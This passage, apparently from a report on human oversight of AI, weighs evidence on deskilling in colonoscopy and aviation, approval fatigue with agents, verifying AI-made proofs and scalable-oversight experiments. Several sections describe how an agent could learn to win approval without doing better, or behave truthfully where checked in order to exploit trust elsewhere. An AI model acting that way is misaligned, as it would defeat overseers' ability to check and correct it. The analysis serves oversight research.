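A change in the patients may have affected this result. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, and the additional patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The doctors' detection rate with the AI on was 25.3 per cent, also lower than the 28.4 per cent they had achieved before the AI was introduced. That difference could be chance, but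 AI usually raises detection, so a change in the patients is an obvious possible explanation.

The fall was also uneven. The five female doctors' rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, about two-thirds of the overall fall. The 14 male doctors' rate fell from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent, a change small enough to be chance. People with unusually high results in one period tend to be closer to average in the next, even if nothing else changes. Budzyń and colleagues suggest this explains why the two centres with the highest starting rates fell furthest. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study has no data on how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which could strongly affect how much they found.

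If the fall is real, the doctors probably did not lose skill in the way the accountants did. Reduced effort or a change in how they search is more plausible, because doctors with nearly three decades of experience are unlikely to forget what an adenoma looks like within three months, especially when they still do almost half of their examinations without AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's eyes travelled less across colonoscopy images when AI was marking them, and another in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre also worried that doctors might put less effort into their own decisions once they had AI.

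The missed adenomas also seem to have been mostly less dangerous ones. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination was nearly the same in both periods, at about 0.06.

### Norway: no fall after the AI was gone

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* and did not find it. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. Thirteen Norwegian endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Before the study, six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies and seven between 100 and 1,000. The outcome was the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp they estimated to be at least 5 millimetres.

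| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experienced** | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| **Less experienced** | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was withdrawn, neither group differed significantly from its starting point. The less experienced group's apparent gain from 31.9 to 36.3 per cent almost disappears once the analysis accounts for which doctor did each examination. In the last phase, four of the group's seven doctors, who had found more polyps to begin with, did 420 examinations, while the other three did 56.

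The study could still have missed a real change. The results are compatible with a change between a fall of about 5 points and a rise of about 2 for the experienced doctors, and between a fall of about 5 and a rise of about 7 for the less experienced. The researchers planned for 688 examinations per phase in each group to detect a 5-point change, but the usual formula requires about 1,370. The experienced group had over 1,000 per phase, while the less experienced group had only 476 in the last phase.

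Ordinary learning may also have hidden a loss of skill among the less experienced doctors. Their last phase came on average 17 months after their first, and they may still have been improving during that time. The AI did not help the experienced doctors even while it was on, so they had little reason to depend on it. Their stable results are therefore weak evidence about doctors who do depend on AI.

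### Japan: three years without a decline

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at one Japanese centre from January 2021 to December 2023. The centre installed AI in half its examination rooms. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it, and excluded examinations by novices. They tracked performance with cumulative summation, a running total that shows whether results are drifting above or below a target.

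Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25 per cent of examinations before the AI was introduced got better over the three years, even in the rooms without it. Doctors who had started below 25 per cent showed no significant change in those rooms.

Three years is a long time, and the same concern about ordinary improvement applies. Without a comparable group of doctors who never used AI, nobody can say whether the better ones would have improved even more. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the results reassuring but points out that the research team included developers of the AI system. (The editorial also describes the Polish fall as greatest among less experienced endoscopists, but all 19 were experienced.)

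### What the colonoscopy studies support

| | Poland | Norway | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Examinations without AI** | 1,443 | 3,274 | 2,356 |
| **Doctors** | Experienced | Experienced and less experienced | All but novices |
| **Outcome** | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more | At least one adenoma, tracked over time |
| **When doctors worked unaided** | On days between AI days | After the AI had gone | In rooms without AI |
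| **Period** | Six months | Three and a half years | Three years |
| **Result** | Down 6 points | No significant change | No decline |
| **Main weakness** | Different patients after the AI arrived | Few late examinations by the less experienced | No doctors who never used AI |

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the difference between Poland and Norway. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so any loss of attention might have worn off once the AI was gone. That fits the idea that they were trying less hard. But the Japanese doctors also worked with and without AI during the same period, and their detection did not fall, so timing can't be the whole explanation.

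The Polish and Norwegian results also contradict each other less than their headlines suggest. A fall of about 2 to 5 points among experienced doctors would be compatible with both. This comparison is rough because the studies measured different outcomes. A doctor could miss more tiny adenomas, which count in the Polish figures, without missing more polyps of 5 millimetres.

The studies do not show that routine AI use permanently erodes the skill of experienced doctors. They also do not rule out a temporary drop while the AI is in use, which would matter a great deal to an organisation that relies on its overseers to catch the AI's errors during that time. They provide little evidence about hospitals where the AI is always on. After the AI was introduced, the Polish doctors still did 47 per cent of their examinations without it, and the Japanese centre had no AI in half of its rooms. The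 Norwegian doctors used it for only one phase, around 100 examinations for most of them. None of the studies followed doctors who had worked with AI on every patient for five years.

### Learning and effort in randomised experiments

Experiments can randomly assign people to use AI, which removes the problem of changing patients, but they usually cover much shorter periods. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. Participants worked on fractions or reading questions for 10 to 15 minutes. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with the problem and its solution, so they could get the answer by typing "answer?". Then the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone got three more problems to do without AI. They could skip any problem, and their pay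 did not depend on their answers.

| | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fractions, first experiment** | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| **Fractions, second experiment** | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| **Reading** | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably too large. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but participants with the AI could pass that filter by copying its answers. The exclusions therefore removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, leaving more weak participants in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers tested everyone on easy fractions before the AI appeared and used that score for exclusions. They also gave the group without AI a sidebar of solutions it had already seen,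 and removed the sidebar at the same point as the AI. The gap shrank to 6 points but remained statistically significant, while the difference in how often people skipped problems was no longer significant.

In the second experiment, 61 per cent of participants with the AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. This group solved 65 per cent of the final problems, compared with 76 per cent for those who had asked for hints or clarification and 89 per cent for those who had not used it. The three groups had scored about the same on the first test. But participants chose how to use the AI. Those who ignored it did much better than the group that never had it, which suggests that they were unusually able or determined, and those who asked for answers may have been less motivated from the start.

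The random assignment allows a rough check. If having the AI harmed only the people who asked for answers, the average gap of 6 points implies that they lost about 10 points (6 ÷ 0.61), close to the 11 points by which their results fell from the first test to the last.

Participants used the chatbot for about fifteen minutes, which is too short a time to forget fractions. They had missed some practice, and some seem to have become less willing to struggle. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, which makes working alone feel harder. They tested people immediately afterwards, so the effect may have worn off by the next morning. A doctor treating a patient also has more reason to keep trying than someone who is paid the same whether or not they do.

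Students who use AI for longer may also learn less. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, studied nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey who practised mathematics with GPT-4, with a version of it designed as a tutor, or with neither. Students given ordinary GPT-4 earned 48 per cent higher grades during practice, but on a later exam without it they scored 17 per cent lower than students who had never had it. The tutor version withheld answers and gave hints prepared with teachers. It raised practice grades by 127 per cent and, as Liu and colleagues note, reduced the later harm.

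Adults with professional training can also finish a task without learning from it. Lenharo reports an experiment by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin at Anthropic (2026) in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task. All could search the web and read instructions, and half also had an AI assistant. On a quiz about what they had learned, the AI group scored 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The AI group did particularly badly on questions that required finding errors in code.

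That detail matters for oversight because an overseer of AI-written code has to find errors. An engineer who learns a new programming tool with an AI's help may deliver working code and still be unable to check the next piece the AI writes. But the quiz covered a single session, and most engineers use a tool for longer, so the experiment can't show whether the gap would close with time.

### What airline pilots forget

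Aviation has the longest record of people overseeing reliable automation. Budzyń and two co-authors made the comparison with aviation in their reply to *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a critical letter by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) that took its title from the study. The reply cited *Flying the Needles*, a 2016 study by Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann.

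Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly an approach by hand in a simulator, following the basic instruments to the runway. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying hours did. A long career therefore offered limited protection, so a hospital that judges its radiologists' unaided ability by their seniority may overestimate it.

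But hand control is only part of flying without automation. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues published *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, a study of 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks usually left to the automation, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step or recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

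Neither study randomly assigned pilots to more or less practice. Long-haul and short-haul pilots may differ in other ways, and 16 pilots is a small group. Still, the pattern suggests which skills an overseer should practise. A radiologist who only judges whether a marked region contains blood is practising the equivalent of a pilot's hand control. To keep her other skills, she also has to decide where to look, connect the scan with the patient's history and notice when an image is too poor to rely on.

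The US aviation regulator has encouraged airlines since 2013 to let pilots fly by hand when conditions are suitable. Bajaj and Sakran similarly want trainee doctors to work through cases without AI. The comparison is limited because pilots can practise in good weather with a colleague monitoring and the autopilot available, and can rehearse dangerous situations in a simulator, whereas a doctor who misses an adenoma may not find out for years.

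### Overseeing agents that never stop asking

Most people in these studies did a task themselves, with or without help. Someone who oversees an AI agent, a system that carries out many steps on its own, may hardly do the task at all. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this kind of work wears down the overseer.

They argue that an agent produces plans, commands and results faster than anyone can read them, and keeps asking for permission to continue, so the user soon stops reading what she approves. They call this approval fatigue. They add that she also starts to use shortcuts. Experienced software developers, for example, may treat an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passes the automated tests. Like Bainbridge's operators, she gradually loses touch with the work she is supposed to check.

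A developer may use human approvals to train the next version of an AI agent, a step that the chemical plants Bainbridge described did not have. Careless approvals then reward whatever a tired person lets through, such as a confident summary or a plan that is easy to skim. The agent could become better at getting approval without becoming better at the task, which would make the overseer's job even harder.

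The argument is plausible, but this is a position paper that reports no new measurements. Some of its evidence comes from developers' own accounts of boredom and inattention, and some from studies of people who wrote essays or made decisions with AI. It also combines problems that call for different responses. An overseer with approval fatigue may be alert again the next morning, so she needs breaks, shorter shifts and fewer requests, but an overseer who has not written code for two years will still have trouble when rested.

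Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent requests authorisation to act in the middle of a long plan. They also expect agents to improve faster than people can adjust. Neither reply establishes how large the effect on unaided skill is. A company could measure this by testing its developers' ability to find faults in code without the agent, then retesting them after they have supervised it for a year.

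### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Hospitals have begun adding safeguards to preserve doctors' skills, according to Diaz (2026) in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma*. They have little evidence about what works. Mori told Lenharo that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

**Scheduled work without the AI** is the most common proposal. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend periods of routine work or simulation with the AI off, and a letter from two Israeli gastroenterologists recommends the same for trainees. The pilot studies support this, since recent practice was associated with better flying. The Polish study casts some doubt on it, because its doctors had AI-free days throughout and their results on those days fell. If the fall was real, unaided work alone was not enough to prevent it. Unaided work might help more if doctors then found out what they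 had missed, for instance by watching a recording with the AI's marks added.

**Hints in place of answers** have the best experimental support, from the Turkish students, and the choices people made in the second fractions experiment are consistent with it. But this evidence is about people learning a skill. Hints make most sense for trainees, since a radiologist with forty scans to read before lunch does not want to be tutored. A hospital could set the tool its radiologists use to ask first-year doctors which regions look abnormal before showing its own marks.

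Judging first reduced reliance on wrong advice in some of the experiments described earlier, but those experiments were too short to show whether it preserves skill. It probably helps, because a radiologist who reads every scan before seeing the AI's result keeps practising. It would also counter reduced effort, as long as she takes the first reading seriously.

Periodic tests reveal a decline in unaided skill but don't reverse it. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to track performance with and without AI separately, so that good assisted results can't hide a fall in unaided ability. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving people who miss deliberately planted errors a break, a change of task or retraining. The choice should depend on why they missed the errors, and an announced examination can help a hospital find out with little effort. If a doctor who has been missing bleeds in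 ordinary work finds them in the examination, she still has the skill but isn't using it. If she also fails the examination, she needs training.

The monitoring itself can do harm. Mitchell and colleagues warn that it is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer may judge overseers' performance using data collected to support them. A doctor who expects a poor result to count against her has a strong reason to avoid the unaided sessions that would help her most.

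### What practice costs patients

If the AI improves care, patients may be worse off when a doctor treats them without it for practice. Zhou reports a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients, in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of examinations with AI and 36.7 per cent without.

Suppose a doctor performs 500 colonoscopies a year with AI available, and her hospital has her do 50 of them without it. On those figures, she will find adenomas in four fewer patients (50 × 0.08). The hospital hopes to gain in two ways. If the AI fails during another 10 examinations in the year, and practice prevents a 6-point fall like the one in Poland, she will find adenomas in 0.6 more patients during the failures. Practice may also make her better in the 450 examinations that she still does with the AI, because she notices more of what it misses. If f is the fall in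 her AI-assisted detection rate that practice prevents, the hospital comes out ahead when

450f + 0.6 > 4,

which means that f must be more than about 0.76 percentage points.

Preparing for failures therefore cannot justify this much practice by itself. The AI would have to fail nearly 70 times a year for the practice to make up for the four missed patients. The case for practice depends mainly on whether it also improves doctors' performance with the AI on. A trial would need nearly 70,000 examinations in each group to detect a difference of 0.76 points, which is far too many for one hospital, so the hospital will have to decide without knowing whether practice has this benefit.

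The estimate of four patients may be too high, because most of the additional growths AI finds are small. In 22 of the trials, doctors found advanced growths in 12.7 per cent of patients when they used AI and 11.5 per cent when they did not, a difference of 0.6 patients in 50. The review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* reports that AI-assisted colonoscopy leads doctors to remove more harmless growths, and that no randomised trial has yet shown that it reduces cancer or deaths. At Zhou's hospital, doctors did no better with AI (40.1 per cent) than without it (41.8 per cent), and the unit stopped using the system.

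The trials may also exaggerate the benefit of AI. In The ASCO Post, Mori suggests that the doctors who worked without AI in those trials may already have been affected by using it on other patients. In the Polish figures, AI raised detection from 22.4 to 25.3 per cent compared with the doctors' unaided work in the same months, but detection with AI was still 3.1 points lower than their unaided rate before the AI arrived. Using the first comparison to estimate how many detections are lost when doctors practise without AI may therefore include a loss that the AI caused.

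Working without AI probably lowers detection most for trainees, who also need the practice most. In Norway, AI raised the less experienced doctors' detection rate by 7.6 points but did not raise the experienced doctors' rate. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (Altal, Jadallah and colleagues, 2026) pooled randomised trials and also found a benefit for beginners. If a hospital switches the AI off for its trainees, today's patients get a somewhat worse examination so that later patients get a better doctor. Medicine has long trained people this way, but usually with a senior colleague watching, and the AI could take a similar role.

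Trainees can easily practice unaided on head scans by reading each scan before they see the AI's output. The patient still benefits from the AI, and the main drawback for the hospital is the extra time. Unaided practice is harder to arrange in colonoscopy because the doctor has to find growths while the camera is inside the patient. The software could run silently and alert the doctor only if he moves past a suspected growth without stopping, but he might then learn to wait for the alert. For rare and dangerous cases, archived scans and recorded procedures are a better way to practice.

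### Skills that can be let go

Some skills may not be worth the effort of preserving. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, they can deal with many of those complications without opening it. Van de Sande and colleagues make a similar point about colonoscopy. A doctor who leaves some of the searching to AI may give more attention to exposing hidden parts of the colon or deciding what to do about a growth. They call this skill reallocation instead of deskilling.

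Chehade's surgeons could do without the skill of opening an abdomen once they had another way to handle the emergencies that required it. Until then, their patients depended on someone who still had that skill. A hospital can apply the same test to reading head scans. An emergency doctor can safely leave this skill to others if on-call radiologists take over when the tool fails and someone else catches its errors. If the hospital still relies on his sign-off to catch those errors, it has to keep him able to read the scans.

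## Overseeing advice the human could not have produced

Practice can maintain an overseer's skills, but it cannot give her an ability that no person has ever had. Suppose a hospital buys a tool that predicts, from a head scan showing no bleed, whether the patient will have one within a week. No radiologist can do this. If the hospital requires counterfactual independence, it must reject the tool, even if the tool would save more lives than any other it owns.

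The hospital could set a modest standard for tasks that people can do fairly well, but this fails in a different way. Suppose that, in the thousand cases from earlier, the AI is right in 99 per cent and the overseer still in 75 per cent, with unrelated errors. Only she is right in about 8 cases and only the AI in about 248, so even if she made every useful override, nine harmful ones would outweigh them. If the hospital certified her for her 75 per cent, her objections would probably do more harm than good. Adding a second such person would not help, since the AI is far above the threshold calculated earlier.

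But producing an answer is only one way to check it. An organisation can sort advice by asking these questions in order and stopping at the first yes:

1. Can a person check the answer directly in the time available?
2. Can a tool check it, if the tool's reliability does not depend on the AI that gave the answer?
3. Can a person judge it with an AI's help, and has anyone measured whether the help makes her catch more errors?
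4. Does the AI have a good record on cases of the same kind?

The order matters because each later question leaves more of the work to the AI. A piece of advice may also need splitting, since a person can often check only part of it.

### Answers that are easier to check than to find

In July 2026, an AI found an answer to the Jacobian conjecture that mathematicians had failed to find but could then check in minutes. The conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to send each point in a space to another point. The Jacobian determinant, which is calculated from the map's derivatives, shows whether the map can be reversed near a given point. The conjecture says that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the whole map can be reversed, so no two points land in the same place.

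Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a three-dimensional map that breaks this rule, found with the company's AI Claude Fable. The mathematician Terence Tao sets it out on his blog What's new, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). With the coordinates renamed x, y and z, the map sends each point to a new point with the coordinates

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy),
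y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),
2x − 3x²y − x³z.

A checker has to confirm that the determinant is −2 everywhere, and that two different points land in the same place. Tao gives three: (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all land on (−1/4, 0, 0). At the second of these points, for example, xy = −3/2, so the first new coordinate is

(−1/2)³ × 13/2 + 9/4 × (−1/2) × (−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4.

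The other coordinates are just as easy. The determinant takes longer by hand, but it needs only ordinary calculus and algebra.

Finding the map was another matter. Tao explains that the determinant could have contained about 1,300 terms with x, y or z in them, all of which have to cancel, so a brute-force search would be very unlikely to succeed. Mathematicians worked out afterwards why they cancel, but nobody needed that explanation to know that the conjecture was false. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, also verified the map with Isabelle, a program that checks proofs. (The conjecture is still open in two dimensions.)

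A student who can differentiate polynomials could not have found this map, so she fails the ability reading. Her approval is still excellent evidence that the map is a counterexample, because she would almost never approve a false one. By Goldman's test, she is a far better check than a radiologist who reads scans well but approves everything. The unaided ability she needs is the ability to check, which an examiner could test by giving her a mixture of genuine and faulty examples.

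safeaipro's *AI human oversight*, a summary of a 2025 paper by Liming Zhu and colleagues, uses the term "solve-verify asymmetry" for the difference in difficulty between producing an answer and checking it. The asymmetry can also run the other way. An AI may write a report in seconds that takes a person a day to fact-check, and in that case an overseer with ten minutes cannot check it directly.

How easily a person can check advice also depends on what it claims. If an AI reports that two clauses of a contract contradict each other, a lawyer can check by reading both. If it reports that no clauses do, she would have to go through the whole contract to be sure. Similarly, a manager can confirm that an AI's rota fills every shift and gives nobody two at once, but not that it is the cheapest possible. Organisations can often ask for advice in a form that people can check, as long as they remember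 that nobody has checked for problems the AI didn't mention.

### Proofs that only a machine can check

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the points where the zeta function equals zero lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. The zeta function is closely connected with how the prime numbers are distributed. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge published the proof only as computer code because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Someone reading forty pages a day would need 17 years to finish.

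The code consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean's kernel, the program that does this checking, applies the same rules whether a person or an AI wrote the proof.

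A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They used four criteria that Kevin Buzzard had published eight days before on his blog Xena, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026): the formal statement must be correct, the code must compile, the code must prove that statement, and the proof must be valid. Computers do most of this work, but people still have to make sure that the formal statement matches what they meant and that the checker is sound.

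The statement was the easier part for the Riemann hypothesis because it was in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it carefully. Two separate tools then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly the one in the library.

Other proofs need closer attention. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard, quoted on Mastodon by theHigherGeometer (2026), estimates that for about 38 of 290 theorems with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only an intermediate result. An overseer who knew only that the code had passed Lean's checks might think that Lean had confirmed the conjecture. To avoid this mistake, she must be able to read the formal statement and know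 the subject well enough to understand it, which requires much less than proving it would.

Checkers can also be wrong. The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", produced with AI assistance, that Lean accepted. de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the disproof exploited a missing check in Lean's kernel. It also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a separately written checker, because of an unrelated bug there. Lean's developers fixed the kernel within an hour of receiving the bug report.

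De Moura, who created Lean, concludes that checking with a second program still works, because the false proof needed two distinct bugs. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, is more sceptical and knows of no case where an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

The episode exposes a weakness in the earlier calculations about second opinions, which assume that errors arise by chance. If two checkers each accept one false proof in a thousand, and their errors are unrelated, both will accept only one in a million of the false proofs that arise by chance. But a search for anything that both checkers accept will find such a proof if it runs for long enough. An organisation whose AI learns from approvals should therefore expect all its checks to miss some of the AI's errors.

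Lean's developers responded by adding more checkers. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is consistent. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) reports that Claude wrote both con-leche and this proof under close human supervision. So Claude had written one of the programs that checked Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Lean's official kernel and several third-party checkers written in different programming languages also accepted the proof, so an error would have had to get past them all. Claude's authorship of con-leche would be a serious objection if con-leche were the only checker.

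Few decisions outside mathematics can be stated so exactly. A tool can prove that the software in an insulin pump never delivers more than a maximum hourly dose, but a person has to choose that maximum. If she sets it too high, the software will pass every check and still harm the patient.

### Judging the answer with an AI's help

Most advice comes with no formal proof, and many answers are too specialised for an overseer to check alone. Researchers in "scalable oversight" look for ways people, often with AI assistance, can supervise systems more capable than themselves. A 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues seemed encouraging because people who could question a language model answered difficult questions better than either the model alone or people without it.

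In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the conversations. Their results suggest a less impressive explanation, that many participants answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's. On a test of factual knowledge, people who got a question right had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who got it wrong, and people did best when they sent none. The pattern did not appear in questions about long stories, which participants could rarely answer from their own knowledge because they had no time to read the stories in full.

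The strategy can outscore both the person and the AI without anyone checking the AI's answers. Suppose a person thinks she knows the answer to 40 of 100 questions and is right about 38 of them. On the other 60 she accepts the answers of an AI that is right 70 per cent of the time, which gives her another 42. The total is 80, compared with 70 for the AI alone. If the AI were right 99 per cent of the time, the same strategy would get about 97, compared with 99 for the AI alone. With either AI, she catches none of its errors on the 60 questions where she needs help.

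Recchia and colleagues then tested whether research helps people find a model's errors. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw an answer from an early version of GPT-4, which was right 75 per cent of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also received research questions from the same model, meant to help them evaluate its answer.

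The participants with this help were right 73 per cent of the time and the others 74 per cent. They would have been right 75 per cent of the time if they had accepted every answer without doing any research. Participants' confidence in the model's answer rose after their research even when the answer was wrong, though it rose more when the answer was right. One participant wrote that nothing had "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and that the AI must therefore be correct. Experts judged that only 39 per cent of the model's research questions were likely to help a non-expert find its mistakes.

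The participants knew little about the subjects, and the experiment tested only simple forms of help. A surgeon might have made better use of 20 minutes on the surgical questions. But the result is a reason not to count research as a check merely because it took effort. An overseer who looks for support for an answer will usually find some, and will probably find more for a better model's wrong answers.

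Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind had more success with a different design. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, they had AI and human raters judge whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini was accurate. An AI that searched the web was right on 87.7 per cent of the sentences, and individual human raters on 75.1 per cent. The researchers ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by the share of runs that agreed. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62 per cent or less, the AI was right only 60.5 per cent of the time, while a majority vote of human raters was right 71.3 per cent of the time. Giving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent.

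The researchers also tried nine ways of showing raters the AI's work on the uncertain sentences. Seeing its reasoning and verdict made raters more accurate when the verdict was right and less accurate when it was wrong, much as fluent explanations had misled the lay people judging moles. Only the version that showed search results and quotations from web pages, without reasoning or a verdict, reliably helped. Raters' accuracy rose from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent where the AI's hidden verdict was right, and did not fall where it was wrong. A majority vote of raters with this help brought overall accuracy to 91.3 per cent.

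This is good evidence that AI can help people check AI. But the design works only if people are better than the AI on some cases and the AI's confidence identifies those cases. The published figures imply that the AI made about 236 errors, about 111 of them in the 280 sentences it was uncertain about. No human rater in the combined system would have seen the other 125. In a later round, when the raters had become more skilled, the quotations no longer improved their accuracy, and seeing the AI's verdict and confidence reduced it.

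The approach has not worked as well on other tasks. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found that giving people the uncertain cases raised accuracy only from 68.9 to 69.3 per cent. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, some of which involved spotting deception or unsafe plans by an AI. On 12.7 per cent of the questions, the AI was wrong and most unaided people were right, so they had much to contribute.

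| | Unaided people | People shown three possible answers by the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Right overall** | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| **Right when the AI was right** | about 76% | about 84% |
| **Right when the AI was wrong** | 36.7% | 20.6% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people corrected far fewer of the AI's errors. If each question had only two possible answers, a person's agreement would have multiplied the odds that the AI was right by about 1.2 without help and about 1.05 with help. Shi and colleagues did not design the comparison to establish cause and effect, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. A second kind of help, which split each question into smaller ones, produced a similar drop.

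An overseer who gets help from an AI therefore tends to still depend on it, but for something different. The raters who saw only quotations no longer relied on the AI's verdict, but they still relied on it to choose the quotations, and it could have left out the page that contradicted its verdict. Using a different company's AI to help would only partly reduce this dependence. In the study by Shi and colleagues, two leading models' errors were more similar to each other than either model's errors were to people's.

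An organisation can test whether the help improves oversight by giving overseers cases that the AI got wrong, some with the help and some without it. If overseers catch more errors with the help, it has extended their ability to check the advice. If they catch fewer, the organisation should treat their approval as deference, however long they spent reviewing the advice.

### Advice with only a track record

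People sometimes have to act on advice they cannot yet check. The tool that predicts a bleed within a week gives such advice, although the hospital soon finds out whether the prediction was right. A health authority that asks an AI where to build hospitals for the next twenty years has to wait much longer to find out.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, sets out the case for simply accepting such advice. A person with access to a reliably more accurate source will be right most often if she replaces her own reasons with its verdict. Mixing in her own judgement makes her right less often. Suppose the AI in the thousand cases is right 99 per cent of the time, and the overseer follows her own view in a random tenth of their disagreements. Compared with always accepting the AI's advice, she gains about one correct decision and loses about 25.

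Lange calls this view AI preemptionism and rejects it. An AI that is usually right can seem infallible, so people may assume that it has already considered whatever they know. It may also give no reasons, in which case someone who has set aside her own has nothing left with which to notice a mistake. Lange proposes that she should defer by default but withhold or revisit her deference in any of four situations:

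- The question lies outside the area in which people have validated the AI.
- There is evidence that the AI is biased or keeps making the same error.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
- She has evidence of her own that the AI plausibly did not consider.

A planner at the health authority could apply all of these without being able to forecast demand herself. She might know that a large employer is about to leave one of the towns. She needs some knowledge of the subject to see that this matters, so Lange expects the rule to keep experts engaged and slow the loss of their skills. That seems optimistic, because someone who defers by default may get very little practice. Lange also thought few AI systems in 2025 met the requirements for deference, which include sustained accuracy and continuing checks on reliability.

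The harder problem is whether a record on cases that people can check says anything about cases that they cannot. Suppose an AI has made 300 correct one-year forecasts. By a common rule of thumb, its true error rate on such forecasts is probably below 1 per cent (3 ÷ 300). But compare two hypotheses about its twenty-year forecasts. On one, the AI is reliable about everything. On the other, it is reliable only where people can check. Both predict the same record, so

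P(record, if reliable everywhere) ÷ P(record, if reliable only where checked) = 1,

and the record leaves the odds between them exactly where they were.

The second hypothesis does not require bad intent. Developers can correct an AI only where they can tell that it is wrong, so elsewhere it may learn to give answers that merely sound convincing. To gain people's trust, a capable system might also answer truthfully where they check, and then exploit it. The record could not reveal this either.

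Lange's first condition already covers the objection, perhaps more fully than he intended. If nobody can learn whether twenty-year forecasts are right, nobody can validate an AI for making them, and the planner should not defer to any of them. She can still use the parts of the advice that someone can check. A plan for new hospitals depends on current ambulance times, which she can look up, and on next year's admissions, which she can compare with the forecast once the figures are in. If the AI is wrong about those, she has good reason to doubt the rest of its advice, but if it is right, that is weaker evidence for the rest than she might think.

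### Predicting what a person would have said

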